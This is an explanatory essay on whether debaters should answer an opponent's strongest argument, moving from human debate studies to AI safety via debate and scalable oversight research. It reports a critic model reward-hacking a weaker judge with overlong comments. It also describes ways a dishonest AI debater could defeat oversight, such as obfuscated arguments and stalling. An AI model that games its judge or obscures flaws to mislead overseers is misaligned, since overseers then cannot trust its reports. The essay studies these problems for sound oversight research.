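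The failed prediction is only weak evidence that the other debaters were irrational. The instructions ranked players by rounds won and then by total votes, but Kell recommended the strategy that guarantees the highest average number of votes. In the first type of round, a player following it makes the safer choice three quarters of the time and is guaranteed an average of 1.5 votes. An opponent who cares about winning rounds can beat that strategy three times out of four by always making the move that turns the safer choice into a 1–2 loss. Choosing each option half the time would guarantee an even chance of winning.

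None of this tests whether judges punish a missing reply. The debaters never made or answered an actual argument, and the grid showed them how the judges would vote. Kell points out that in a real tournament, debaters don't know in advance which choices the judges will reward or punish. He also cites John Graham's suggestion that debaters choose arguments that are less exposed to attack, and notes that Graham had no quantitative evidence for it.

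The experiment gives a reason not to assume that what debaters usually do helps them win. Nearly two thirds of these debaters failed to take full advantage of an opponent who followed a fixed rule, even though they knew the payoffs and got feedback after every round. Real judges are less predictable and explain less, so if experienced debaters often avoid strong arguments, the habit could persist for years without helping them win.

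### Which judges are likely to punish avoidance

Judges are most likely to punish avoidance when they keep notes and hear the opponent name the unanswered argument. Notes and reminders both address the lapse of attention that Rogers and Norton found. Their listeners weren't trained debate judges, so it is uncertain how much training adds. A judge who also knows that the argument was predictable has good reason to treat silence as an admission, although Jin and colleagues' results suggest that many people would still not be suspicious enough.

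A casual audience will probably punish a debater who abruptly changes the subject, but not notice when one fluently answers a related point instead of the one raised. Viewers who already like the speaker may be especially unlikely to check whether the original point was answered, if they are mainly judging whether they like the speaker.

The number of judges also affects how risky it is to dodge an argument. Suppose three judges decide by majority, and each votes against a dodging debater only if they notice the dodge. If each judge independently has a 30% chance of noticing, the debater loses about 22% of the time. If each has a 70% chance, the debater loses about 78% of the time. Compared with a single judge, a panel therefore makes dodging safer when judges are inattentive and riskier when they are attentive. An opponent who points out the dodge reminds all three judges at once, which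 can raise the whole panel from the lower chance of noticing to the higher one.

Some judges will notice a missing reply and still not punish it heavily. A judge who follows WUDC's rule on unrebutted arguments, for example, gives the argument its original weight and adds no penalty for what the silence might imply. If that weight is small compared with the rest of the debate, the debater can leave the argument unanswered and still win.

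## How the judge combines arguments

Judges combine arguments in different ways. Some add up all the arguments, while others decide by the single best point or stop as soon as one side exposes a flaw. A reply that wins under one of these persuasion rules can be useless under another.

### One case under five rules

Suppose the opponent gives three arguments for banning cars from a city's centre: cleaner air would save lives (which the judge scores at 6 points), there would be fewer road accidents (3 points), and there would be less noise (1 point). The debater has time to answer one of them, and a reply either refutes the argument completely or leaves it untouched. A reply works 40% of the time against the air argument, 50% against the accident argument and 90% against the noise argument. These numbers are invented, and the example leaves out salience and any new points the debater could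 make.

A judge might add up the strengths of the unrefuted arguments, average them, or count only the strongest. A judge might also treat unanswered arguments as conceded. We assume that a conceded argument counts double, because the judge no longer discounts it for doubts. Under the one-flaw rule, the opponent loses if the debater refutes even one argument.

The table gives the opponent's average score or, for the one-flaw rule, the opponent's chance of winning. Lower numbers are better for the debater.

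| Judging rule | No reply | Answer air (6) | Answer accidents (3) | Answer noise (1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add them up | 10 | 7.6 | 8.5 | 9.1 |
| Average them | 3.3 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| Count only the strongest | 6 | 4.8 | 6 | 6 |
| Treat dropped arguments as conceded | 20 | 11.6 | 15.5 | 18.1 |
| One flaw is enough | 100% | 60% | 50% | 10% |

Answering the argument about air is the best choice under every rule except the one-flaw rule, where it is the worst of the three replies. Under the averaging rule, refuting the argument about noise helps the opponent, because that argument was lowering the average. This happens only if the judge drops refuted arguments from the average. If the judge counts them as zeros instead, the refutation lowers the opponent's score slightly, from 3.3 to 3.

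One case can't show whether ignoring the strongest argument is a dominated strategy, so the next table covers arguments of any strength that are all equally easy to refute. It then covers the car ban again, but with the argument about air impossible to refute.

| Judging rule | Ignoring the strongest argument when all are equally easy to refute | Ignoring the argument about air when no reply can refute it |
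| --- | --- | --- |
| Add them up | Dominated | Best (answer accidents) |
| Average them | Dominated | Neutral (silence and a failed reply give the same score) |
| Count only the strongest | Dominated | Neutral (no reply changes the score) |
| Treat dropped arguments as conceded | Dominated | Worse than a failed reply |
| One flaw is enough | Neutral | Best (answer noise) |

The opponent can also adapt to the rule. Under the one-flaw rule, the opponent in the example loses 90% of the time by including the argument about noise, but would lose only 40% of the time by arguing from clean air alone. A sensible opponent would therefore omit the weaker arguments, leaving the debater only the strongest one to attack. The opponent has the same incentive under an averaging judge. But if dropped arguments count as conceded, the opponent gains by adding more arguments.

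### Cases that need every step

These results depend on how the arguments support the conclusion. If a case needs all its steps, a debater can defeat it by refuting the weakest one. If each argument supports the conclusion independently, refuting the weakest leaves the others intact, so the debater has to deal with the strongest.

*The Code of the Debater* (Snider, 2008), a textbook on American policy debate, gives a formula for cases that need every step to hold. The affirmative team proposes a plan, and the judge multiplies the size of the problem by the share that existing measures won't solve, then by the share of that remainder that the plan would solve. In Snider's example, rear-end collisions cause 10,000 deaths a year. Existing measures won't prevent 80% of these deaths, and the plan would prevent half of that 80%, saving 4,000 lives. But a disadvantage of the plan would cause 5,000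 deaths, so the negative team wins.

Halving any number in that product halves the result, so the negative team should attack whichever number it can reduce by the largest proportion. If the disadvantage caused only 3,000 deaths, the negative team could accept the figure of 10,000 and still win by showing that the plan would prevent less than 37.5% of the remaining deaths.

When arguments are independent, by contrast, the judge multiplies the odds from each piece of evidence, on Kovařík and Carey's measure of strength. Suppose the opponent has three pieces of evidence that favour their side by 8 to 1, 4 to 1 and 2 to 1, and the debater has one that favours their own side by 16 to 1. A judge who starts at even odds ends up at 4 to 1 for the opponent. Refuting the opponent's weakest piece reduces that to 2 to 1, and the debater still loses. Refuting the strongest changes the odds to 2 to 1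 in the debater's favour.

The debater can also win by outweighing the opponent's strongest evidence. A second independent piece of evidence worth 16 to 1 would leave the odds at 4 to 1 in the debater's favour without any refutation. In Kovařík and Carey's model, each debater presents the strongest evidence for their own side, whatever the other has said, and neither refutes anything.

Most real cases mix the two structures. The three arguments for the car ban are independent, but the one about air is a chain in which the ban has to reduce traffic, less traffic has to improve the air, and cleaner air has to save lives. A debater who shows that drivers would just use other roads has refuted the opponent's strongest argument at its weakest step. Refuting the argument about noise and hoping the judge forgets the rest would instead be the weak-man tactic that Aikin and Casey describe.

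### Do weak arguments dilute strong ones?

There is some evidence that people do something like averaging when they judge arguments. Obermaier and Koch (2024) report four experiments in *The paradox of argument strength*, published in Scientific Reports. Participants read an invented article or Facebook post that gave one strong argument for a proposal, either alone or after several weaker ones, and then rated the proposal on five-point scales.

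| Proposal | Participants analysed | Strong argument alone | With weak arguments | With moderate arguments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Renovate a cultural centre | 153 | 3.88 | 4.22 | not tested |
| Reroute a railway line | 172 | 3.75 | 3.47 | not tested |
| Renovate a swimming pool | 118 | 4.32 | 4.04 | not tested |
| Have an annual health check | 123 | 3.56 | 3.11 | 4.07 |

Weak arguments reduced support in three of the four experiments and increased it in the one about the cultural centre. Obermaier and Koch explain the increase by saying that the weak arguments for the centre weren't weak enough, since participants rated them slightly above the middle of the scale. They proposed this explanation after seeing the result, so the health-check experiment is a better test of it. In that experiment, they had students rate the arguments beforehand and correctly predicted that moderate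 arguments would help and very weak ones would hurt. The very weak ones included a free video about cholesterol and a chance to get out of the daily routine.

Even where adding weak arguments lowered a proposal's rating, people gave the strong argument more weight than each weak one. In the railway experiment, participants who saw only the three weak arguments rated the proposal 2.70. Those who saw the strong argument as well rated it 3.47, much closer to the rating for the strong argument alone. If they had weighted all four arguments equally, the rating would have been about 2.96.

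Other studies disagree about when dilution occurs. *“Top 10” reasons* (Weaver, Hock and Garcia) reports four studies in which even mildly strong reasons made a message less persuasive when they appeared beside strong ones. The messages listed reasons to quit smoking, vote or exercise, and government agencies and a non-profit had chosen the reasons. This result is hard to reconcile with the benefit of moderate arguments in the health-check experiment, unless "mildly strong" and "moderate" describe different levels of strength.

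A newer preprint, *When Less is More*, found mixed evidence that adding a weak argument reduces persuasion. Its first study suggested that it does, but its second failed to replicate this. The third found that a weak argument reduced persuasion when it opposed the reader's initial position. In an article for the Rotman School of Management, a researcher suggests that giving many arguments may have opposing effects that roughly cancel out. In the same researcher's survey of 249 people, 59% expected that giving more arguments would be more persuasive.

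A debater shouldn't rely on dilution to weaken the opponent's best point, because Obermaier and Koch's participants never heard an opposing speaker, always heard the strong argument last, and had little reason to care about the topics. The findings are more useful for planning a debater's own speech. A good answer to the opponent's strongest argument may work better without several weak ones before it.

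### Dropped arguments in competitive debating

Competitive debaters often learn that a dropped argument counts as conceded. This norm stops judges from supplying a reply that the team never made. But Snider writes that a team doesn't automatically lose by dropping a point, because the result depends on which point it dropped. In the example about collisions, the negative team could leave the 10,000 deaths unchallenged and still win because of the disadvantage.

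The norm puts debaters under severe time pressure. In the policy format that Snider describes, the first affirmative rebuttal speaker has four minutes to answer every negative issue, after 12 or 13 minutes of negative speeches. Snider expects each team, by the last rebuttals, to select the issues that can win the debate and explain why they outweigh the others. Teams can't introduce new lines of argument in their rebuttals, so a team that neglected an issue earlier has limited ways to recover.

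This pressure can encourage token replies, which mention even the strongest argument without really engaging with it. With the dropped-argument rule in the car-ban example, a serious attempt to refute the argument about air leaves the opponent with 11.6 points on average. Three one-sentence replies that refute nothing leave the opponent with only 10, because the judge no longer treats any of the arguments as conceded. Judges can discourage this by treating an empty reply as no reply.

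*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* used the norm in its prompts for AI debaters, which required them to address every major opposing argument and included the warning "Dropped arguments are considered conceded". The AI judges, however, had discretion over the penalty. They were told to assess a dropped argument's strength as if the other side had answered it, and then consider whether the failure to answer seriously weakened the silent side's case.

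The jury consisted of two copies each of three language models. It was unanimous in only 23 of 60 debates (38.3%). Another 11 debates had one dissenting judge, 19 had two, and 7 split the jury evenly. Six judges voting at random would be unanimous about 3% of the time, so the verdicts weren't random, but a debater could not reliably predict what a particular judge would reward. The opposition side won 71.7% of debates, although the researchers had tried to choose balanced topics.

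The study's main findings do not rely on the jury. The study also did not compare debates with and without dropped arguments, so it doesn't show whether the norm changed any verdict. Debaters could not easily ignore their opponents' arguments, because each rebuttal had to quote the opposing claims it answered, but they could still choose which claims to quote.

Some AI judges may not combine arguments in any consistent way. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) tested models as legal judges. The smallest models were hard to sway in three-way trials with competing arguments but the easiest to sway in two-way trials. The paper attributes this to the smallest models being worse at telling competing arguments apart and so deciding more randomly. With a judge like that, it would matter little which argument a debater answered. If the debater doesn't know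 the judge's rule but expects some consistency, answering the strongest argument is a sensible default, since it was the best choice under four of the five rules in the car-ban example.

### AI debate and the one-flaw rule

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) reject the requirement to answer everything and want the debaters to follow a single line of argument. In their example, Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Neither lists the beaches, the weather and everything else that might matter.

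If Alice had responded to Bali by switching her answer to Hawaii, she should have lost, because Bali was enough to defeat her original answer. Irving and colleagues have in mind debaters that have already learned in training to use their best arguments, so if one abandons an argument, the judge can infer that it had no good defence. The same rule would be harsh in an ordinary conversation, where people learn from each other and change their minds.

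A single line of argument can represent a huge tree of possible arguments because each debater chooses the branch that looks worst for the other side. The judge can assume that the branches a debater skipped would have helped that debater less, much as Glazer and Rubinstein's judge draws conclusions from the facts a debater didn't show. This assumption depends on the debaters' skill. If Bob overlooks the best objection to Alaska, the judge may never hear it.

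The one-flaw rule keeps the debate on that line. Irving and colleagues consider it enough to expose a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments, even if the opponent gave several. In their example, Alice states how many primes there are up to 1,048,576 and how many of them are in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. They then split that half the same way. After 20 halvings, only one number is left, and the judge can check whether it is prime. Bob can ignore everything else because Alice's total is right only if every part is right.

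Irving and colleagues also describe a game in which silence is an admission. Two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about which it is before a judge who can't see it. Each may reveal one pixel and cannot lie about it. If Alice says a certain pixel is green and Bob knows it isn't, he can win by revealing it. If he doesn't, he is in effect admitting that she is right. The inference is sound because the judge knows that Bob has seen the photograph, which avoids the uncertainty in Shin's model. Irving and colleagues played the game only informally, and found it extremely hard to lie successfully when both players knew how to play.

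Human judges may not accept the one-flaw rule. Suppose Bob makes an emotionally convincing point and a less convincing one, and Alice shows that the less convincing one was misleading. Alice should win under that rule, but the judge may still believe the point she left unanswered. In the car-ban example, a debater who answers only the argument about noise has a 90% chance of winning under the one-flaw rule. If the judge instead adds up the arguments, the same reply leaves the opponent with an average of 9.1 points out of 10.

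Irving and colleagues suggest telling judges about the rule. For cases that combine several pieces of weak evidence, they also suggest requiring debaters to state their confidence in each point, so that a weak point is open to attack only if the debater who made it was overconfident. If the opponent is 60% confident that the ban would reduce noise, the other debater has to show that the claim deserves less than 60% confidence, not just that it is uncertain. This directs attention to the most overconfident claim, which could be the strongest argument or the weakest.

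Stated confidence fixes a problem with the one-flaw rule, because a car ban could be worth having for the cleaner air even if it did nothing about noise. An opponent could protect every claim by stating low confidence in it, but the claims would then give the judge less reason to support the ban. It is uncertain whether judges can handle such statements, and Irving and colleagues say experiments are necessary because people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

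### A judge who runs out of patience

Kovařík and Carey examine how a judge's limited patience affects a debate. In their "feature debate", the debaters take turns revealing true facts about the world. The judge updates correctly on each fact but will hear only N from each side. If the answer depends on no more than N facts, the debate favours the truth, because either debater could reveal all of them alone. If it depends on N + 1 facts, the judge can end up completely wrong.

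Avoidance can be the best strategy in a debate that is too short. Suppose a claim is true only if ten separate facts hold. All ten hold, but the judge initially gives each a 50% chance. With five turns each, the honest debater can reveal only five of the facts, which leaves the judge's belief in the claim at 1 in 32, or about 3%. The dishonest debater wins by spending all five turns on irrelevant facts.

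This works because Kovařík and Carey's judge ignores how debaters choose what to reveal. A judge who treated silence as an admission would conclude that the dishonest debater had no failed fact to show. Feature debates also don't let the honest debater claim that all ten facts hold and challenge the other side to name an exception. Kovařík and Carey think allowing such broad claims would be an especially promising improvement.

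A simplified version of their stalling example shows how much a debater can gain by wasting time. A claim is true because three facts hold, and the judge initially gives each a 50% chance. Each debater has four turns, and the honest debater speaks second in every round. The dishonest debater raises unlikely problems that have unlikely fixes, and each problem keeps the judge's estimate at zero until the honest debater spends a turn on its fix.

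| Problems the dishonest debater raises | Turns left for the three facts | Judge's final estimate if the honest debater fixes every problem | Honest debater's reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 100% | +1 |
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 25% | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 12.5% | −0.75 |

If the honest debater leaves one problem unfixed, the estimate ends at zero and the reward is −1, the lowest possible. So the honest debater should answer every misleading argument, even if that means giving up their own evidence. The dishonest debater still gains from stalling, since two problems are enough to turn a certain loss into a draw.

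The advice changes if each problem takes three turns to explain away. If there is one such problem, the honest debater can explain it away and reveal one fact, which brings the estimate to 25%. If there are two, explaining both away would take six turns, which is too many, so the estimate stays at zero whether the honest debater answers the strongest argument or ignores it.

The order of speaking also matters. A dishonest debater who speaks last can save a problem for the final turn, when nobody can fix it. Kovařík and Carey also describe questions where each new fact reverses the judge's opinion, so the last speaker wins. They suggest checking how much the rewards change when the debaters swap places. If the rewards change a lot, the debate is probably not leading the judge to the truth.

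### When nobody can find the flaw

The one-flaw rule assumes that a debater facing a false argument can find the false step. AI debate researchers call an argument obfuscated when it has so many plausible steps that the honest debater can't find the error, even though they know the conclusion is wrong. If one of a hundred equally plausible steps is false, a debater who challenges one at random will expose the error only 1% of the time.

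In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a protocol called prover-estimator debate, which changes who chooses the claim to challenge. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives a probability for each. The prover then picks an estimate to dispute and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. The estimator doesn't have to find the error, but it can't skip the strongest of the smaller claims because it has to give a probability for every one.

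If an estimator gives each of a hundred independent steps a 99% chance of being true, the whole argument has only a 37% chance. Raising each estimate by one percentage point would make the conclusion certain. The protocol's guarantee therefore relies on a stability assumption, which rules out arguments whose conclusions depend on such small differences in the estimates.

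## Assigned positions and freely chosen ones

A debater assigned the wrong answer may have no sound rebuttal to the opponent's best argument. If the judge doesn't penalize evasion, that debater may do best by changing the subject. A debater who can choose an answer can instead defend the one with the better arguments.

### Choosing the better answer

Suppose two equally skilled debaters argue about whether a bridge is safe to reopen. Both know it isn't, because inspectors have found a crack in a main girder. The table gives invented chances of winning for a debater who has to argue that the bridge is safe.

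| Response to the inspectors' report | Chance of winning |
| --- | --- |
| Deny that the crack exists | 10% |
| Concede the crack and argue that it is harmless | 20% |
| Change the subject to the cost of keeping the bridge closed | 30% |

A debater with a fixed side should change the subject. Now suppose both debaters can choose their answers before the debate starts. If they choose the same answer, the judge decides who argued for it better, and each wins half the time. The next table shows one debater's chance of winning.

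| | Opponent argues "unsafe" | Opponent argues "safe" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debater argues "unsafe" | 50% | 70% |
| Debater argues "safe" | 30% | 50% |

Arguing "unsafe" is 20 points better whatever the opponent does, so both debaters choose it, and neither has a reason to avoid the report.

The option to switch helps less once the debate has started. A debater who began with "safe" and has just heard the report does better to change the subject than to switch, unless the judge lets debaters who switch win more than 30% of the time. Irving and colleagues give a debater who switches no chance of winning, as in their example of Alice moving from Alaska to Hawaii. A debater who discovers a mistake midway is therefore no better off than one with an assigned position.

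Free choice can also lead the judge to the wrong answer. If the judge is so attached to the bridge that "safe" would win 70% of contested debates, both debaters should argue "safe" to improve their chances of winning, and the judge may never hear about the crack. With assigned positions, the judge would still reach the right answer 30% of the time.

Suppose the true answer would win 70% of contested debates on four questions out of five, and 30% on the fifth. The judge is right 80% of the time if debaters choose their answers and 62% if they have assigned positions. But when debaters choose, every mistake occurs in a debate where both debaters agree, so the judge gets no warning.

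### Why nobody should have to lie

Irving and colleagues want debaters to choose their own positions. In their design, both debaters state an answer at the start, and they may give the same one. Irving and colleagues don't want to reward an AI for fooling a human, partly because this would explicitly train it to deceive. They also say nobody knows in advance what fooling the human would mean.

The debate is still zero-sum when both sides defend the same answer. Irving and colleagues hope that each debater will then try to win by finding details and counterarguments that the other missed. They also suggest telling judges to punish a misleading statement once the other debater exposes it, even if the original question remains unanswered.

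A debater with no good answer can also admit ignorance instead of bluffing. In the holiday example, Alice could argue that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare, and Bob would have to find a clear advantage of Bali to defeat her. But the judge should reward admitting ignorance only when the debater successfully argues that the ignorance is justified, because otherwise it would win every debate.

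All this depends on the central claim of Irving and colleagues, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In the bridge example, this means the true answer wins more than half of contested debates. Obfuscated arguments threaten that claim, and *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes them as a way for a dishonest debater to force a draw. If a draw is worth as much as an even chance of winning, a debater who can always force one gains nothing by choosing the true answer.

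### Committing to one lie

Irving and colleagues want debaters to choose their own positions, but in their 2018 image experiment they assigned one to be honest and the other to lie. They reasoned that if the honest debater can beat any liar, honesty is the best strategy, and AI debaters that learn to play optimally will be honest.

The debaters saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing a total of four or six pixels to the judge, a neural network that couldn't see the rest of the image. They could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, and couldn't lie about them. In one version, the liar committed to a particular wrong digit before the first pixel was revealed, and the judge picked whichever of the two claimed digits fitted the pixels better. In the other, the liar didn't commit to a digit and won if the judge picked any wrong one.

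| Pixels | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest debater wins, no commitment | Honest debater wins, commitment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |

Irving and colleagues call commitment "crucial". Accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. Commitment added 14.5 points with six pixels and 25.5 with four, and the rest of the gain came from having debaters choose the pixels.

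Commitment helps the honest debater by letting it choose different pixels to answer each lie. Having the judge choose between two digits instead of ten would not make the game easier by itself, because the researchers played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies, and the liar won if any of them succeeded. If the same pixels appeared in all nine games, the honest debater would win them all only when the true digit fitted those pixels best out of all ten, which is also what it takes to win without commitment.

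For example, suppose the digit is a 5. If the liar has committed to 8, the honest debater can reveal the pixels that best distinguish a 5 from an 8. Without commitment, those pixels might leave 6 as a plausible answer, and the liar could use the remaining turns to make the digit look like a 6 instead of having to overcome the strongest evidence against 8.

Commitment also made the order of play less important. With four pixels and no commitment, the honest debater won 68.4% of the time when the liar went first and 51.0% when it went first itself. With commitment, the figures were 86.7% and 83.8%.

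The lies that still succeeded were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues think this was probably because the rules banned revealing blank pixels. Otherwise, an honest debater could have disproved an 8 by revealing a blank pixel where an 8 would have a stroke. So even a debater with the true answer may be unable to rebut an argument if the rules exclude the necessary evidence.

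These results support holding debaters to an answer once they have given it, and debaters could still be free to choose that answer. They don't show what debaters would choose, because one of them always had to lie. The game also had no natural language, and a search program with full access to the judge chose the pixels for both sides, so the effect may be much larger or smaller when people or language models debate in words.

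### Conceding a point without changing sides

A debater with an assigned position may still be able to concede individual points. In Glazer and Rubinstein's main model, debaters can't raise facts that favour the other side, and the best rule leads to mistakes in three of 32 combinations. They also mention, "as a curiosity", a rule that lets debater 1 concede a fact and leads to no mistakes.

The rule arranges the five facts in a circle, so fact 1 follows fact 5. If debater 1 shows that a fact favours debater 1, debater 2 wins only by showing that one of the next two facts favours debater 2. If debater 1 concedes a fact, debater 2 wins only by showing that the fact just before it or one of the two just after it favours debater 2.

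Suppose facts 1, 3 and 5 favour debater 1, who deserves to win but loses under the rule for the main model. The table gives each possible opening under the new rule.

| Debater 1's opening | Facts that could win for debater 2 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Show fact 1 | 2 or 3 | Debater 2 wins with fact 2 |
| Show fact 3 | 4 or 5 | Debater 2 wins with fact 4 |
| Show fact 5 | 1 or 2 | Debater 2 wins with fact 2 |
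| Concede fact 2 | 1, 3 or 4 | Debater 2 wins with fact 4 |
| Concede fact 4 | 3, 5 or 1 | Debater 1 wins |

Debater 1 can win only by conceding fact 4. The same is true, with a different fact to concede, in five of the 16 combinations where debater 1 deserves to win.

A debater who doesn't deserve to win can't exploit the rule. Every opening amounts to a claim that three particular facts favour debater 1. Debater 1 claims facts 1, 2 and 3 by showing fact 1, and facts 3, 5 and 1 by conceding fact 4. A debater without a majority can't truthfully make such a claim, just as in the debate where debater 1 names three facts.

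The concession works because the judge and both debaters know what it signals. A judge who took it literally would just count fact 4 against debater 1. The variant therefore shows that banning concessions can deprive a judge of useful information, but it gives a debater little reason to expect credit for conceding a point in front of an ordinary judge.

### Who chooses the answer in AI debates

Researchers have tested several ways of deciding who defends which answer. Some use consultancy, in which a single adviser replaces the two debaters. The adviser tries to persuade the judge of one answer, and the judge can ask questions.

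| Protocol | Who chooses the answer | Who argues against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assigned debate | The researchers | A debater assigned the other answer |
| Open debate | One debater | A debater who has to take the other answer |
| Irving and colleagues' design | Each debater | The other debater, if they disagree |
| Generator and critic | The generator | A critic who earns more if the judge rejects the answer |
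| Consultancy | The researchers | Nobody |
| Open consultancy | The adviser | Nobody |

In assigned consultancy, the adviser usually defends the wrong answer half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), for example, ran each consultancy once with the correct answer and once with the incorrect one. An adviser assigned the wrong answer has a strong reason to avoid the evidence against it, and there is no opponent to point out the omission. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in Michael and colleagues' earlier experiments with human advisers and judges, judges made many of their errors because the adviser obscured relevant evidence.

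Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared open debate with open consultancy on nine sets of questions. In consultancy, which has a single adviser, the judge was equally convinced whether the adviser had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. In debate, where the adviser faced an opponent, the judge was much better at spotting wrong choices but slightly worse at accepting right ones.

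The second effect matters because the models usually chose correctly. They did so for 88% of questions about a text that the judge couldn't see, 84% of other text questions and 71% of questions with images. As an example with invented acceptance rates, suppose a model chooses correctly 84% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of its answers, right or wrong. The judge is then right 77.2% of the time. If an opponent reduces acceptance to 80% for right answers and 50% for wrong ones, the judge catches five times as many of the model's mistakes, but the judge's overall accuracy falls to 75.2%. In the experiment, open consultancy produced higher overall accuracy than open debate on the questions about a hidden text.

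However, every debater in this experiment defended an assigned position rather than one it had chosen. The researchers identified the debater whose answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly. They left for future work the version where both debaters may defend the same answer.

A critic that must always oppose the chosen answer has a similar problem to a debater assigned a false position. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a generator solved maths problems and a critic commented on each solution. A weaker model then judged the answer eight times. The generator's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. One version of the critic's prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but this version used the same reward rule. If the critic confirmed a correct solution and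 all eight verdicts favoured the generator, the critic would receive nothing, while a misleading objection that changed one verdict would give it 0.125.

In early runs without a word limit, the critic's comments became much longer, and it won on almost all problems by exploiting the judge's preference for long answers. The researchers restored the balance with limits of up to 150 words, but they acknowledge that such limits can also keep a critic from explaining a real flaw clearly. A critic required to attack every answer may produce criticism without substance.

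### Models that argue against their own beliefs

Debaters might evade more when they don't believe the position they've been assigned. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested how beliefs affect debates about moral dilemmas and contested opinions. They asked four language models 300 questions several times, in different wordings. They kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently, and treated those answers as the models' beliefs. The models then debated each other on both sides of every question, with three turns each and a weaker model as judge.

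All four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. But when another model compared pairs of arguments without being told which matched the speaker's beliefs, it rated the ones that didn't match as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also contained more evidence, more attacks and more engagement with the opponent.

This is some evidence against the idea that debaters evade when they don't believe their own side. It doesn't show whether debaters defending a false answer evade, because these questions had no established right answer and good rebuttals may have existed on both sides. A debater can also attack an opponent repeatedly without addressing their strongest point.

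The persuasive advantage might also arise because the judge tended to share the debaters' beliefs. Arguments that matched those beliefs would then win more often even if they were no better. The judge usually favoured the same side of a question whichever models were debating, with about 85% agreement across the simultaneous debates.

Carro and colleagues also let models choose a side after telling them about a judge who probably disagreed with them. The models often chose the judge's side, but they rarely abandoned their own when they knew nothing about the judge. Choosing the judge's side is the danger in the bridge example, where both debaters defend whatever the judge already believes. In the experiment, however, the other debater had to take the opposite side, so the judge still heard both sides.

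Assigning opposing positions may also fail to keep debaters in disagreement. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* required debaters to argue consistently with a broader view as well as with their assigned statement. For example, a debater defending a false claim about US aviation policy in the 1970s had to argue in line with the false view that supersonic aircraft never existed. The researchers added this rule because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards a shared position and only word it differently.

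### Debaters who may give in

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when models can adopt each other's answers. They selected 620 expert-level questions on which two models disagreed and one was right. In the debate condition, each model had to keep defending its original answer. In the other condition, the models looked for the source of their disagreement over up to five turns and could switch sides at any turn.

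Weak judges were right 62.1% of the time when the models could switch and 49.2% when they couldn't. The second figure is about chance, since the judges were choosing between one right answer and one wrong one. When the judges read separate arguments from the two models, with no exchange between them, they were right 57.0% of the time.

The improvement isn't necessarily due to concessions, because the models that could switch were also instructed to find the truth together, while the debaters were trying to win. Stronger judges did slightly better with debate. When switching was possible, the judges also had little to decide, since the models agreed in at least 96% of cases and the judges almost always accepted the agreed answer. On average, the more accurate model in each pair started with the right answer on 64.6% of these questions, so always trusting that model would have worked slightly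 better than letting the two negotiate.

The models didn't reliably concede to the better argument. GPT-4o abandoned a right answer about 86% of the time and a wrong one about 87% of the time, so its concessions were almost useless for telling which answer was right. When two models settled on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an "agreement trap", neither defended the right one. A debater assigned to the right answer would at least have kept arguing for it, although the judges in the debate condition picked it only about half the time.

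## Experiments with AI debaters

AI debates should be a good way to test whether avoiding an opponent's strongest arguments helps a debater win, because researchers can run the same debate hundreds of times and change a single speech. But so far they have mostly measured whether the judge reaches the right answer. None of the experiments below reports how often debaters left the opponent's strongest argument unanswered, or whether doing so hurt their chances of winning.

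A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could delete each argument from a transcript in turn and identify the strongest as the one whose deletion most changes the judge's verdict. They could then replace the reply to that argument with a new point of the same length and ask the judge again. Any change in the verdict would show what the debater gained or lost by avoiding the argument.

The closest available evidence comes from debates in which researchers removed a whole round of replies. This evidence helps estimate r in the earlier worked example, where r is the share of an argument's force that a reply removes. It reveals little about c, the penalty for silence, because a judge has no reason to suspect a debater of avoiding an argument when the rules gave neither side a chance to reply.

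### From human debaters to self-play

The first trials used people in place of AI systems. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* lists Barnes and Christiano's 2020 trials among several negative results with human debaters and judges. In later experiments on reading questions, debate also failed to improve judges' accuracy significantly, whether each debater had one turn or two.

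Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, got better results with longer and more flexible debates. Their 19 participants, most of them from New York University's debate team, argued about hard questions on science fiction stories. The judge couldn't read the story and saw only the short quotes the debaters chose to reveal. Judges were right in 84% of debates, compared with 74% of consultancies, where the judge heard from only one adviser. The debates were also about a third shorter than the consultancies.

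If a debater didn't reply to an argument, these judges could ask for a reply. After the opening statements, the judge spoke in every round and could ask questions or tell a debater what they still had to prove. The judge also stated a current probability for each answer, which both debaters could see, so they had a good idea of which arguments were working.

A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they finally gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each time they chose to continue the debate. Suppose a judge is 80% sure of an answer and thinks another round is equally likely to raise this to 90% or lower it to 70%. Continuing would improve the judge's expected score by about 0.047, slightly less than the 0.05 penalty, so the judge should stop. In 33% of the debates that judges got wrong, they had stopped after a single round or immediately after changing their minds,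 so the debaters had no chance to refute the judge's final reasoning.

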